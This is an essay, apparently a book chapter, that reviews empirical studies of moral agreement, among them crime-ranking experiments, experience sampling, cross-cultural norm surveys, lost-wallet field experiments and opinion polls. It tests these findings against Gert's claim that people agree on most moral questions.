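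Brunswik (1956) called representative design "a formidable task in practice" and thought it would ideally require research projects on a scale unknown in experimental psychology. According to a Brunswik Society (2022) essay, psychologists have objected ever since that situations can't be sampled, or at least not easily. Even his followers often abandoned it. Dhami and colleagues examined 42 studies in his tradition that used invented cases. In 33 of them, the researchers had combined details without regard to which combinations occur in life, and none of those 33 had screened out unrealistic combinations.

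None of the surveys and experiments discussed so far drew its moral situations at random from people's lives. An easier precaution is to repeat a study with a second list. Theriault and Young (2018) report that people see moral claims as largely like preferences, and they checked this with 24 claims they had written and 22 adapted from a questionnaire on moral foundations. A second list protects against the peculiarities of the first but less against omissions that both share, and two lists by moral psychologists may well leave out the same uneventful situations.

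## Ranking crimes: agreement found by selecting agreed cases

The law professor Paul Robinson and the psychologist Robert Kurzban set out to show that people can in some cases agree on how much punishment a particular offender deserves, which many legal scholars used to think impossible. Their paper *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (2007) reported a study in which people ranked 24 short crime scenarios by how much punishment the offender deserved.

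In the scenario at one end of the range, a man called John pays for dinner at an all-you-can-eat buffet and takes two whole pies away for a friend, against the posted rules. In the scenario at the other end, he kidnaps an eight-year-old girl for ransom, rapes and tortures her, and strangles her after her parents have paid. The scenarios in between include thefts, assaults, robberies and killings. Orin Kerr notes in a review for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend each other's work, that some scenarios also raised questions of self-defence, duress or insanity.

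People put the cases in nearly the same order. *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice* (Jones, Robinson and Kurzban, 2007) reports a Kendall's W of 0.95, where 1 means all the rankings were identical. *Putting Desert in Its Place* (Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein, 2013) describes a rerun of part of the study and gives the original figure as 0.88, which is still high.

Jones and colleagues compare the 0.95 agreement on crimes with results from other tasks to show how remarkable it is. People judging brightness in a perception experiment also reached 0.95. Readers of travel magazines who ranked eight destinations reached 0.52, and economists who ranked the top 20 economics journals reached only 0.095, or 0.396 for the top ten. But the comparison favors the crime study, because it is easy to rank cases as different as stealing pies and murdering a child, while the 20 journals were all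 near the top of their field. A fairer test would have economists rank everything from the leading journals down to a student newspaper, or have the public rank 20 thefts of similar value.

In a large group, W is close to the average rank correlation between two people. In the Baltimore data that Miethe used, the average correlation between two people's ratings of crimes was .311. The tasks differed, so the choice of cases may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is a good reason to look at how Robinson and Kurzban chose their cases.

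### Twelve disputed offences

They also ran a second study, with 12 scenarios about offences that had caused public debate, such as drunk driving, drug offences, late-term abortion, prostitution, date rape and bestiality. People's rankings of these varied widely. According to Robinson, Jones and Kurzban (2010), in *Realism, Punishment, and Reform*, 23.4% of respondents would have imposed no criminal liability for prostitution, 21.9% none for marijuana use and 42.2% none for bestiality, although all three were crimes. The chance that two randomly chosen respondents disagreed about whether to impose liability was therefore 0.36, 0.34 and 0.49 respectively.

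These percentages correspond to 15, 14 and 27 people out of 64, the smallest sample that would give all three. If the sample was that small, the figure for bestiality has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The figures also measure views on what the law should punish, and someone who would not convict a prostitute or her client may still think what they did was wrong.

Robinson and Kurzban chose the first set of cases because they expected people to agree on them, and the second because the offences were controversial. With cases selected this way, the two studies can show that both kinds exist, but not how common each kind is.

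### People who condemn murder but disagree about who is a murderer

In *Some Realism About Punishment Naturalism*, Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2009) criticized the idea that people share detailed intuitions about most forms of crime. They argued that its proponents ignore research showing deep disagreement over what is wrong and how wrong it is.

Almost everyone condemns murder, but Braman and colleagues point out that Americans are divided over whether a battered woman who kills her sleeping husband is a murderer, and over a man who kills an attacker when he could easily have fled. People who condemn rape disagree about a male student who persists in intercourse after a woman has repeatedly and emphatically objected. People who condemn theft disagree about whether squatters have property rights and whether friends may share digital copies of songs. All these people could agree with Gert that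 killing, or taking what belongs to someone else, needs a justification.

Robinson and his co-authors replied that some of these disagreements are about whether a wrong is justified, not about what is wrong. One of their critics' examples is a man who can reach his best friend's wedding only by stealing a bus ticket from a wealthy passenger. Americans tend to think he should not take it, and Indians are more likely to think he may. Robinson and his co-authors say that both groups consider theft wrong and differ only over whether the wedding justifies it. This distinction is reasonable for a theory of criminal law, but people who disagree about the justification still have different policies on taking the ticket.

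The distinction also doesn't cover every case. Braman and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Mark Alicke, who found that people's norms affect what they think happened, including whether someone acted voluntarily or caused the harm. Two jurors who hear the same evidence might agree that sex without consent is rape and that nothing justifies it, but disagree about whether the woman consented.

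### The clock radio and the father's ashes

The main reply was that the critics had misread the study. Robinson and colleagues had never claimed that people agree about every theft or every killing. They define the "core" of wrongdoing as whatever people in different social groups strongly agree about, and they had found such agreement only in certain cases of violence, theft and deception.

They also explained that they had based the 24 scenarios only on principles they knew to be nearly unanimous. For example, it is worse to harm a person than to damage property, worse to cause harm on purpose than recklessly, and worse to cause it recklessly than carelessly. They avoided facts whose importance people might dispute. In one scenario, the offender steals a clock radio from a car. They write that agreement would have fallen if he had stolen the ashes of the owner's father instead, because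 people differ over how much the ashes matter.

For deception, the researchers used a shop clerk who shortchanges a customer, because nearly everybody expects to receive the right change. The reverse case, in which the customer receives too much and says nothing, would have risked more disagreement, since the restaurant experiments showed that customers differ considerably in what they do when they get too much change.

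If the core is defined as whatever people agree about, their agreement about it is trivial, but two of the findings are not. The first is that the core contains anything at all, since many legal scholars assumed it was empty. The second is that people who shared the principles also ranked the cases similarly. They could have ranked them differently, because each principle only compares cases that are otherwise alike. People can agree that harming a person is worse than damaging property and still disagree about whether a slap is worse than stealing a microwave. When Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein asked people to choose sentences for these two crimes, the average was slightly higher for stealing the microwave, the reverse of the order Robinson and Kurzban had found.

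People can agree in some detail on how to rank a long list of different crimes if a researcher removes the facts they would argue about. Robinson reports in *Judgments about Justice as a Human Universal* that two ranking studies designed to find where agreement on the core ends did not find the limit, though he accepts that there is one. His *Disagreements about Justice* (2013) adds that further from the core, people rely more on reasoning, experience and personal values, which differ from person to person.

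Robinson and colleagues also challenged their critics to produce the same level of agreement with disputed cases. They doubted that anyone could, and claimed that once a disputed fact has destroyed agreement, adding facts can't restore it. That claim seems wrong. Suppose people disagree about whether stealing the ashes is worse than stealing the radio. If the man who takes the ashes also beats the owner unconscious, nearly everyone will rank him as the worse offender. Robinson and colleagues themselves say people will agree when the interests at stake are so unequal that minor disagreements don't matter. Agreement can therefore depend as much on how far apart two cases are in seriousness as on whether their facts belong to the core.

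Braman and colleagues did not take up the challenge, which they thought was irrelevant to their point. They accepted that diverse people agree on something in the core. But they argued that the method leaves out exactly those aspects of murder, rape and fraud that people fight about, so it can't predict who will see what as a crime. They also thought the method was useless to reformers. Robinson and his co-authors had advised reformers not to waste effort on core intuitions, such as the belief that murder deserves more punishment than attempted murder. Braman and colleagues answered that most debates about criminal law are about something else.

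They are right about the debates. But judging a finding by its bearing on live controversies also selects cases. It leaves out every theft that a court handles without public controversy, and those thefts matter a great deal to Gert's claim.

### Adding one fact to each comparison

Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein tested how much the rankings depend on what the scenarios leave out. They arranged 12 of the 24 scenarios in six pairs and asked 530 people from an online panel which offender in each pair should be punished more. Half read the original wording, and the other half read an extra fact about one offender in each pair. The table shows the percentage who thought the first crime deserved more punishment, contrary to the order that Robinson and Kurzban had found.

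| First crime and second crime | Added fact | Original wording | With added fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking pies; stealing a T-shirt | T-shirt thief apologises and pays | 6% | 41% |
| Stealing a drill; stealing a microwave | Drill thief has stolen before | 25% | 81% |
| Slap; head-butt | Head-butter completes therapy | 25% | 63% |
| Assault at a station; robbery and beating | Station attacker vows to do it again | 20% | 52% |
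| Death by pit bull; baby's death in a car | Hiding of the dogs | 22% | 33% |
| Burning a woman; rape and murder of a child | Killer of the woman is a psychopath | 9% | 11% |

Pairwise disagreement over the six comparisons averages 0.28 with the original wording and 0.40 with the added facts. Kendall's W for the 12 scenarios hardly changed, at 0.836 for the first group and 0.816 for the second. The two measures differ because W reflects the ranking of all 12 crimes. Many of the 66 possible pairs are far apart, such as taking pies and burning a woman to death, whereas each of the six comparisons in the table is between neighbours in Robinson and Kurzban's order. W can therefore be high even when people disagree a good deal about similar crimes.

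Real offenders have criminal records, and some of them apologise, so the bare scenarios may overstate agreement about real cases. But the added facts were also selected, and every one of them pushed against the usual order by making the less serious offender look worse or the more serious one look better. If the microwave thief had been the one with a previous theft, agreement would probably have risen. So 0.40 is no better than 0.28 as an estimate for real cases.

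The same people also chose a sentence for each crime from 30 options, from no liability to the death penalty. For the baby's death in a car, only 14.5% of those who read the original wording chose the most popular sentence. The chance that two people drawn at random would choose the same sentence can't be higher than that share, so they would choose different sentences at least 85% of the time. That counts ten years and eleven years as a disagreement, but the range covering about 95% of answers ran from two weeks in prison to execution.

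This doesn't contradict Jones and colleagues, who claim only that people agree on the order of crimes. They think a society can choose its maximum punishment and then use the ranking to set the others. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein doubt that this would satisfy people, who are more likely to notice the sentence in a particular case than its place in a hierarchy.

### A small core or a small remainder

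Gert thinks people agree about nearly everything. Robinson and colleagues describe almost the reverse, a "small core" of near-unanimity, with disagreement increasing the further a case is from that core. They say their study was never meant to show that people agree on "everything, or even a lot".

The two descriptions could both be true if one is about kinds of crime and the other about crimes committed. Suppose there are 100 kinds of crime, with pairwise disagreement of 0.05 for the 10 kinds in the core and 0.40 for the other 90. If each kind counts once, average disagreement is about 0.37. If each crime committed counts once, the average is 0.12 when the core kinds make up 80% of crimes committed and about 0.30 when they make up 30%.

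Robinson and colleagues give some support for the first possibility. They chose the most common offences for the agreement study, and say that any other offences in the core are unlikely to be common. But some disputed offences are not rare either, such as drunk driving and marijuana use, which were in the second study, and sharing songs, which is one of their critics' examples. Police records would be a poor guide to how often people use marijuana or share songs, because those involved seldom have reason to report it.

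A common offence can also include many disputed instances. Theft is common, but the researchers in the agreement study removed anything contentious from the thefts they used. They are willing to extend the result to other thefts because most objects, like the radio, have an agreed value. That is plausible for things sold in shops, but an agreed value helps less when people dispute who owned the thing or whether the owner had given permission.

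Gert's claim is also about verdicts, and people can agree on a ranking without agreeing on verdicts. Robinson and Kurzban deliberately included a borderline case, the pies, and people nearly agreed on where it ranked but disagreed about whether it should be a crime.

Even a complete record of crimes would leave out most of the occasions that matter to Gert. It would include shoplifters but not the customers who could have stolen something but paid for it. These customers probably outnumber the thieves many times over, and they belong on the list if we count occasions when someone had an opportunity and something to gain but didn't commit the crime. People who thought about copying an album but bought it belong there too.

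## What people judge and do in everyday situations

Police files don't include the customers who could have stolen something but paid for it, so researchers have to study ordinary days to learn about them. Some have questioned people at random moments or filmed them at home. Others have asked people in dozens of countries about common situations, and one group handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets to see how many of the people who received them would contact the owners.

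### Moral events at random moments

Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014), in *Morality in everyday life*, came close to the sampling Brunswik had in mind. They recruited 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada and signaled their phones five times a day for three days, at random times between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. At each signal, participants said whether they had done, been the target of, seen or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. If so, they described it in their own words.

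Of the 13,240 reports, 28.9% contained an event, with moral acts (15.3%) slightly more common than immoral ones (13.6%). At that rate, something a person would call right or wrong happens in three or four hours of a twelve-hour day. About half of the events (50.6%) concerned care or harm, 13.9% fairness and 12.8% honesty. No other category reached 6%.

A questionnaire with equal numbers of items for each of the five original moral foundations over-represents purity. A fifth of its items concern purity, compared with only about 6.5% of the events that fitted one of those foundations.

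Liberals mentioned fairness, liberty and honesty more often, and conservatives mentioned loyalty, authority and purity more often. Hofmann and colleagues call these differences a matter of nuance. They are differences in what people mentioned, not disagreements about the same act. A conservative who describes a disloyal friend and a liberal who describes an unfair boss might each condemn both the friend and the boss.

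People were more than twice as likely to hear about an immoral act as about a moral one, although they reported doing and receiving more good than bad. This supports Gert's idea that people hear about a biased sample of moral life. But the bias is toward wrongdoing, and his argument depends on a bias toward disputes. People can agree about the wrongdoing they hear about. For example, two colleagues who gossip about a third one's affair probably agree that he behaved badly.

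One of the study's two main limits as a test of Gert's claim is that participants decided for themselves what counted as moral. The 71% of reports with no moral event must include many occasions like the one when the shop assistant gave correct change without thinking about it. They could also include some hidden disagreements. For example, a man who underpays his cleaner might report nothing for the same hour in which she reports an injustice.

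The reports are also limited because they come from the participants themselves. Bollich (2015) calls self-reports an inadequate substitute for measuring moral behaviour, because people may not describe their conduct accurately. The researchers who collected the reports did show descriptions of participants' deeds to 249 other people, who rated the deeds of religious and nonreligious participants as equally right or wrong on average. But this compares two groups of deeds, so it doesn't show how often two people would disagree about the same deed.

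### Small requests at home

Video recordings capture what people do without relying on what they notice or admit. In *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023) used recordings of home and village life among speakers of eight languages on five continents. They looked for moments when one adult asked another for immediate help or visibly needed it, for example to pass a knife or take a pot off the fire. In about 41 hours of recordings, with 363 people, they found 1,100 such moments, or one every 2.3 minutes.

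That is about 26 an hour in groups averaging nearly four people, whereas Hofmann's participants reported a moral event in fewer than a third of the hours they were asked about. Hardly anyone thinks of passing a knife as a moral act, but it fits the rule for counting omissions because the person could refuse and save some effort.

Where the researchers could classify the final response, 752 people helped (79%), 90 refused (9%) and 108 ignored the request (11%). Whether the people were related made no clear difference. Of the 90 who refused, 67 gave a reason, such as being busy, and only six simply said no. Those who helped almost never explained why.

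The 21% who didn't help shouldn't be counted as disagreeing with the 79% who did, because their situations may have differed. When somebody asks for a knife, a woman holding a baby is in a different situation from a woman with her hands free, and a person who says "I'm busy" is claiming a difference of this kind. People who offer a reason also seem to accept that they need one. This resembles Gert's first premise, that certain acts require a justification, although Gert classes helping as an ideal, not a requirement. In all eight languages, people usually treated a refusal to give easy help as something to explain, which favours Stratton-Lake's view that morality sometimes requires such help.

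The recordings don't show whether people agree on which reasons are good enough. The researchers counted only how each request ended, and a person who gave up after a refusal may not have been convinced by the reason.

Cultures varied somewhat. Among speakers of Murrinhpatha in northern Australia, the odds that someone would ignore a request were about three times the average across the languages, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 5.9. Joe Blythe, who made those recordings, speculates that people ignore requests to deal with persistent demands for goods and services. If so, silence that would be insulting in an English home could be an acceptable way of saying no in that community.

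All these requests took little effort to fulfil, and the people knew each other. Rossi and colleagues contrast them with earlier experiments in which anonymous people divided sums worth a day's wages or more, and cultures differed noticeably. The recordings also exclude business meetings, service encounters and requests involving children. They are good evidence of what happens between friends at dinner, but little evidence of what the same people would do for a stranger if helping meant giving something up.

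### Appropriate behaviour in 90 societies

The largest study of everyday judgments, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies. It combined 15 behaviours, such as eating, singing, flirting and arguing, with ten situations, such as a funeral, a bus and a job interview. Participants rated some of the 150 combinations from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 6 (extremely appropriate).

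The societies ranked the combinations of behavior and situation similarly. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) quotes Kimmo Eriksson's example that people all over the world think it inappropriate to listen to music on headphones at a funeral but appropriate when walking down the street. The researchers conclude that norms vary far more between situations than between societies.

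Societies differed in how strict they were overall. Those that cared more about protecting individuals than about loyalty, authority and purity tended to be more permissive. The survey measured these priorities by asking which of two wrongs people would choose if they had to, such as causing somebody pain or being disloyal to their kin. On the resulting scale, Ethiopia scored −1.9 and Sweden 1.3, and each extra point was associated with an average rating about 0.28 higher. The model therefore predicts average ratings about 0.9 of a point higher in a society like Sweden than in one like Ethiopia.

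Whether a gap of 0.9 produces opposite verdicts depends on where the ratings lie. Suppose a strict society and a permissive one give these ratings:

| | Strict society | Permissive society |
|---|---|---|
| **Headphones at a funeral** | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| **Eating on a bus** | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| **Talking in a park** | 5.0 | 5.9 |

The societies rank the behaviors in the same order, and their ratings have a correlation of 1. But if 3.5 separates inappropriate from appropriate, they give opposite verdicts on eating on the bus. In Miethe's terms, they have relative consensus without absolute consensus. A general difference in strictness causes disagreement only about behaviors near the cutoff, so its effect depends on how much everyday behavior falls there.

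The gap in strictness was wider for behaviour people considered vulgar and narrower for behaviour they found inconsiderate. This supports Gert's view, because inconsiderate behaviour is bad for other people and his rules are mostly about harm. The survey also covers things he wouldn't count as moral issues at all, such as reading a newspaper at the cinema, which participants tended to fault for making no sense.

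#### Reasons to expect less agreement than the averages suggest

The survey paired every behaviour with every situation, including kissing in a job interview and bargaining at a funeral. These extreme combinations make societies look more alike, just as adding murder to a list of minor offences raises the correlation between two groups' ratings. Participants also rated how common each combination was, and these ratings correlated at .84 with ratings of how appropriate it was, so a good part of the agreement is about things that hardly anyone does.

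The comparison between societies also relies on averages, with about 54 people rating each combination in each society. As in Miethe's data, averaging over that many people hides most individual differences. This also weakens the survey's finding that people everywhere have the same objections to the same behaviour. The researchers divided the societies into a more and a less individualistic half, and the shares of people who called each combination vulgar correlated at .96 between the halves. With roughly 160 raters in each half, we would expect a correlation of about .95 even if two individuals' answers correlated at only .1. The figure is good evidence that the two halves have similar average views of what is vulgar, but not that any two people in the same society agree. Eriksson and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people within a society generally agree about such matters,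 and that research is better evidence on this point than their own averages.

The researchers left kissing out of the survey in Saudi Arabia, and both kissing and flirting out of the survey in Kuwait, to comply with local ethics reviews. These omissions affect only a small part of the data, but the two countries probably differ from many others on the missing questions.

Participants were 27 years old on average, and more than half were students. Students in different countries may resemble each other more than their grandparents do. To check for this, the researchers compared their samples with representative surveys, and the societies' scores for religious belief correlated at .81. This suggests that the samples rank the societies by religious belief fairly accurately, but samples of young people could still understate the gaps between societies.

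Ratings had changed little since a similar study about twenty years earlier, and the changes were mostly in the same direction everywhere. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies compared, and flirting became less acceptable in about four-fifths of them. The similarity between societies therefore isn't just a coincidence of old customs.

### A widow who eats fish

How much agreement a study finds depends partly on which situations it asks about. For *Culture and Moral Development* (1987), Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller interviewed Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar and residents of a Chicago neighbourhood about many cases involving family life, food and religious custom. Both groups condemned a man who kicked a sleeping dog. The Indians also condemned a widow who ate fish several times a week and a son who had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father died, but the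 Americans saw nothing wrong with either. The Americans condemned a husband who beat his wife for going to the cinema again without telling him, while the Indians tended to think he was within his rights.

The psychologist Elliot Turiel and two colleagues replied that many of these differences come from beliefs about facts. People who believe that fish arouses a widow's desires, and that acting on them would harm her dead husband's spirit, think that eating it injures someone. Americans also think it wrong to injure people. On this view, the two groups apply much the same principle but disagree about what causes harm.

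Gert similarly sets aside disagreements about facts. This works best when the facts can be checked, as with a patient's prognosis, because we can then ask what people would think if they were better informed. Nobody can check whether a dead man's spirit suffers when his widow eats fish. The argument is also less convincing in the husband's case, since both groups know that a beating hurts. And even if the disagreement about the widow is only factual, an Indian and an American deciding whether to serve her fish would still choose differently, as would the two doctors who disagree about a prognosis.

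The two studies can both be right. Eriksson's behaviours are things people can do anywhere, and the researchers asked local collaborators to report any that would not be relevant in their society. That is a sensible way to make a survey comparable across societies, but it tends to exclude customs that matter in only one place, which are what Shweder and his colleagues were looking for.

A widow's diet raises a moral question at many meals in Bhubaneswar and at almost none in Chicago, so there is no single list of ordinary situations on which to compare the two cities. Measured disagreement between them may be considerable if we weight situations by how often they occur in Bhubaneswar. It may be much smaller if we use frequencies from Chicago, because the widow's diet would then count for very little.

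### Verdicts on 100,000 disputes

Many everyday conflicts arise within a single culture, between people who would largely agree on how to behave at a funeral or on a bus. For *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022) collected 108,307 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, with almost nine million comments. They note that few people will ever have to allocate a kidney, but nearly everyone has to deal with awkward in-laws at a wedding. Communication and relationships were the most common topics. Many of the conflicts arose from norms that philosophers would usually call conventional, which is a reason to include manners in a study of ordinary morality.

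Commenters can blame the poster, the other side, everyone or nobody, or they can ask for more information. After 18 hours, the forum's software gives the post the verdict of the highest-scoring comment. For 65.3% of posts in 2018 and 55.1% in 2019, the verdict was that only the other side was at fault.

These percentages show how often each verdict won, but not how close the votes were. Pairwise disagreement would be 0 if commenters were unanimous about every post and 0.50 if they split 51 to 49 on every post, yet the percentage of posts with each verdict, including the 55%, could be the same in both cases.

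Even the average split would not show whether disagreement is concentrated in some posts or spread across all of them, which matters to Gert's claim. If D is about 0.25, commenters might be unanimous about half of the posts and evenly divided over the other half, or they might split 85 to 15 on every post. The first case fits Gert's picture of morality as a clear set of disputes surrounded by agreement, though with many more disputes than he expects. In the second, there is modest dissent everywhere and no distinct minority of contested posts.

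To distinguish these cases, one needs to know how many posts divide commenters, and how evenly. Scruples, a dataset that Lourie, Le Bras and Choi built for AI research from the same forum, could show this because it records how many people gave each verdict. But it would cover only the conflicts that people chose to post. It might also overstate agreement, because commenters can see which verdict is winning. Chen and colleagues found that people often weaken their judgments when they learn they are in the minority. Others in the minority may not comment at all.

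Posts where the poster was found at fault drew an average of 108 comments, compared with 79 for posts where only the other side was at fault. The researchers link this difference to controversy, but people may also comment more because they enjoy telling someone off.

Forum studies provide little evidence about differences between societies. Eriksson and colleagues cite Yudkin and colleagues' *A Large-Scale Investigation of Everyday Moral Dilemmas* as part of a broader shift toward studying common conflicts, and note that most of this research has looked at dilemmas within one culture.

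### Lost wallets in 40 countries

Giving the right answer on a survey or a forum takes little effort. In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues tested what people do when the right action takes more. In 355 cities in 40 countries, research assistants handed a wallet to an employee at a bank, theatre, post office, hotel or public office, saying they had found it around the corner and had no time to deal with it. The wallet was a transparent card case containing a key, a shopping list and three business cards with the owner's email address. Some wallets also held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers counted how many employees emailed the owner within 100 days.

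Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The increase appeared in 38 of the 40 countries. But the average rate ranged from 14% in the lowest country to 76% in the highest. Ethics Unwrapped's *Lost wallet found honesty* lists Switzerland and Norway as the most honest countries and China and Morocco as the least, with the United States in the middle.

Pairwise disagreement in behaviour was 0.48 for wallets without money and 0.50 for wallets with money, which is about as high as it can be. The chance that two employees act differently is about 0.69 if one is from the country that returned the most wallets and the other is from the country that returned the fewest. People behaved more uniformly within the lowest country, where the chance is 0.24, than within the highest, where it is 0.36.

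#### Disagreement, weak compliance or different institutions

A second version of the wallet experiment, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, suggests that the wallet results don't show disagreement about whether to return lost property. In this version, the researchers also left $94.15 in some of the wallets. They asked 299 members of the public and 279 economists to predict the results for the United States.

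| Money in wallet | Reported, three countries | Public's prediction, US | Economists' prediction, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| **$13.45** | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| **$94.15** | 72% | 55% | 66% |

Employees were randomly assigned a wallet, so the difference between 46% and 72% means at least 26 in every 100 would report the wallet with $94 but not the one without money. These people can't think that a lost wallet belongs to whoever is holding it. When the wallet had no money, they probably thought the loss was too small to matter, or meant to write and never got round to it.

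In surveys in the same three countries, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Adding a key to the wallet raised the reporting rate by 9.2 percentage points. A key is useful only to its owner, so employees seem to have cared about the owner. Both results suggest that many employees who didn't report a wallet shared the judgments of those who did.

People can behave very differently even when nearly all of them make the same judgment. Suppose 95% of employees who receive a lost wallet think they ought to contact the owner, 60% of those do it, and nobody else does. Then 57% of employees contact the owner. Pairwise disagreement, the chance that two randomly chosen employees differ, is about 0.10 for the judgment and 0.49 for the behaviour.

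Conduct varies even within one person. Hofmann and colleagues found that people who had done something good earlier in the day were more likely than average to report doing something bad later. Giving up a seat on the bus doesn't usually change someone's moral opinions a few hours later. Since one person's conduct can vary while their opinions stay the same, some of the differences in conduct between people must also come from something other than their opinions.

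The differences between countries are harder to interpret. The researchers recorded only emails, so an employee who put the wallet in a lost-property box, gave it to a manager or waited for the owner to come back would count the same as one who kept it. How often employees did these things may depend on workplace rules and on whether people in that country normally email strangers. The researchers showed that security cameras, bystanders and American states' laws on lost property did not explain why money made a difference, but those tests do not show why employees reported 14% of wallets in one country and 76% in another.

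Most of the variation between countries remained after the researchers allowed for national income. Countries with higher rates also tended to have favourable geography, inclusive political institutions, better education and values that extend moral norms to people outside one's own group. A difference in those values would be a real moral difference, since people can disagree about what they owe a stranger. But these conditions tend to occur together, and forty countries are too few to separate their effects with confidence. The surveys about stealing covered only three countries, so they don't show whether people in the countries with the lowest rates think keeping a wallet is wrong.

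The predictions are also relevant to Gert's view that people misjudge how much they agree. Among members of the public, 64% expected reporting to fall as the amount of money rose, and 18% expected it to rise. They overestimated how often people in the three countries would report wallets without money and underestimated how often they would report those with $94. They understood that more money is a stronger temptation but gave little weight to how much worse it feels to take it. People who make this mistake will underestimate other people's scruples.

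### Agreement within and between societies

Within a society, these studies support Gert's claim better if it is about what people judge than if it is about what they do. Many people who fail to help or to return a wallet act as if the same rule applied to them as to everyone else, by making excuses or by behaving better when the owner has more to lose. This fits his description of people who make exceptions for themselves. But if his claim is that people's policies nearly coincide, the wallet results are a clear counterexample, because returning lost property is one of the plainest moral matters and employees split almost evenly on whether to do it.

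People in different societies seem to agree most about which everyday acts are worse than others, particularly when an act bothers somebody else. They agree less about how bad an act must be before someone shouldn't do it. They can disagree completely about customs of food, mourning and family authority, which are part of ordinary life for the people who follow them.

Measuring this would require combining these methods. Hofmann and his colleagues sampled moments at random but got one person's account of each, while Eriksson and his colleagues got thousands of judgments about situations the researchers chose. If people in several countries judged the events that Hofmann's participants described, we could calculate D for the part of moral life that North Americans notice, but not for events they overlook, such as someone giving correct change or passing a knife.

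## Which cases are contested, and why

No one has yet asked people in several countries to judge a random sample of moral events, so opinion polls are the broadest evidence about which matters people dispute. Pollsters choose subjects that people argue about, so we can't use their results to estimate how much of moral life is contested. But the results can help show whether contested matters form a separate group, as Gert's account suggests, or whether matters range gradually from agreed to disputed.

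### A continuum without a gap

Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports a May 2026 poll on 20 behaviours. The sample was 1,001 American adults, according to the Miami Herald. Birth control ranked highest, with 83% calling it morally acceptable, followed by divorce (74%), sex between unmarried people (65%) and gay or lesbian relations (62%). Between 57% and 59% found stem cell research on human embryos, having a baby outside marriage, gambling and wearing fur acceptable, and 52% said the same of the death penalty. On abortion, 49% said it was acceptable and 41% said it was wrong. Opinion was almost evenly split on doctor-assisted suicide and medical testing on animals. Sex between teenagers was acceptable to 35%, and cloning animals to 27%. Extramarital affairs and cloning humans were among the behaviours that most people condemned.

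It is hard to say where on this scale agreement stops and dispute begins. Pairwise disagreement ranges from about 0.20 for the most condemned behaviour, which 89% called wrong, to 0.50. At least 12 of the 20 behaviours split people more evenly than 70 to 30.

The same is true internationally. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports, for each of 25 countries, the share of adults who consider each of nine behaviours morally unacceptable. The pollsters did not ask about pornography in India, so there are 224 results. The percentages are widely spread. Each ten-point band from 0–9% to 80–89% contains between 15 and 32 results, and the top band contains seven. If moral questions came in two kinds, we would expect the percentages to bunch near 0 and 100 for the agreed questions and near 50 for the contested ones.

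The number of contested cases depends on where we draw the line. If we call a behaviour contested in a country when at least 10% of adults depart from the majority view, 84% of the 224 results are contested. The share falls to 41% with a threshold of 30%, and to 22% with a threshold of 40%. Pollsters' descriptions don't settle which threshold to use. In an earlier analysis, Gallup found "widespread agreement" on both birth control and the use of human embryonic stem cells. In 2025, according to the Baptist Standard, 90% of Americans accepted the first and 63% the second, which puts pairwise disagreement (the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree) at 0.18 and 0.47.

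Gert could answer that the pollsters left out the uncontroversial questions. If they had asked about tripping up strangers or stealing from friends, a great many questions would have drawn nearly unanimous answers. That is probably right, but agreement would still decline gradually from those questions to the most contested ones. We could say that people largely agree on most questions, but the "small number" of controversial ones would depend on how much disagreement we chose to count as controversy.

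### Countries that agree on opposite things

The table shows the percentage of adults in four of the countries who call each behaviour morally unacceptable. I calculated the last row from the others, giving each behaviour equal weight.

| | Sweden | United States | South Africa | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Affairs** | 77 | 90 | 69 | 92 |
| **Marijuana** | 59 | 23 | 48 | 91 |
| **Gambling** | 32 | 29 | 50 | 89 |
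| **Pornography** | 36 | 52 | 64 | 85 |
| **Abortion** | 5 | 47 | 65 | 93 |
| **Homosexuality** | 5 | 39 | 49 | 93 |
| **Alcohol** | 7 | 16 | 40 | 83 |
| **Divorce** | 4 | 23 | 38 | 45 |
| **Contraceptives** | 1 | 8 | 27 | 28 |
| **Average pairwise disagreement** | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

By this measure, Swedes and Indonesians agree among themselves equally well, while South Africans are close to the maximum disagreement of 0.50. But a Swede and an Indonesian drawn at random would differ on 58% of the questions, and about 89% of the time on abortion or homosexuality. Homosexuality is hardly contested within either country, but it becomes one of the most contested subjects in the survey when the population includes both.

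Something similar can happen inside one country. Gallup found Democrats 55 percentage points more likely than Republicans to call abortion acceptable. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen Democrat and Republican have a 55 to 65 percent chance of disagreeing, depending on the exact shares in each party. However, majorities in both parties accept divorce, gambling and birth control, and few people in either accept affairs or cloning.

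A behaviour can also become more or less contested over time. Acceptance of birth control fell from 90% to 83% in a year, which raised pairwise disagreement from 0.18 to 0.28. Evans and colleagues report that 59% of Kenyan adults called divorce wrong in 2013 and 30% did in 2025. The majority view changed, but Kenyans were only slightly less divided in 2025 than in 2013.

### Gert's four sources of lasting disagreement

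Gert thinks that informed and impartial people can disagree permanently for four reasons, apart from disputes about facts.

One reason for disagreement, according to Gert, is that people differ over whom morality protects. He observes that people argue about whether the rule against killing covers a foetus, whereas with other mammals they argue mostly about the rule against causing pain. He says even most meat-eaters think this rule protects animals to some extent, but they accept weaker reasons for hurting an animal than for hurting a person. That fits the near-even split over medical testing on animals.

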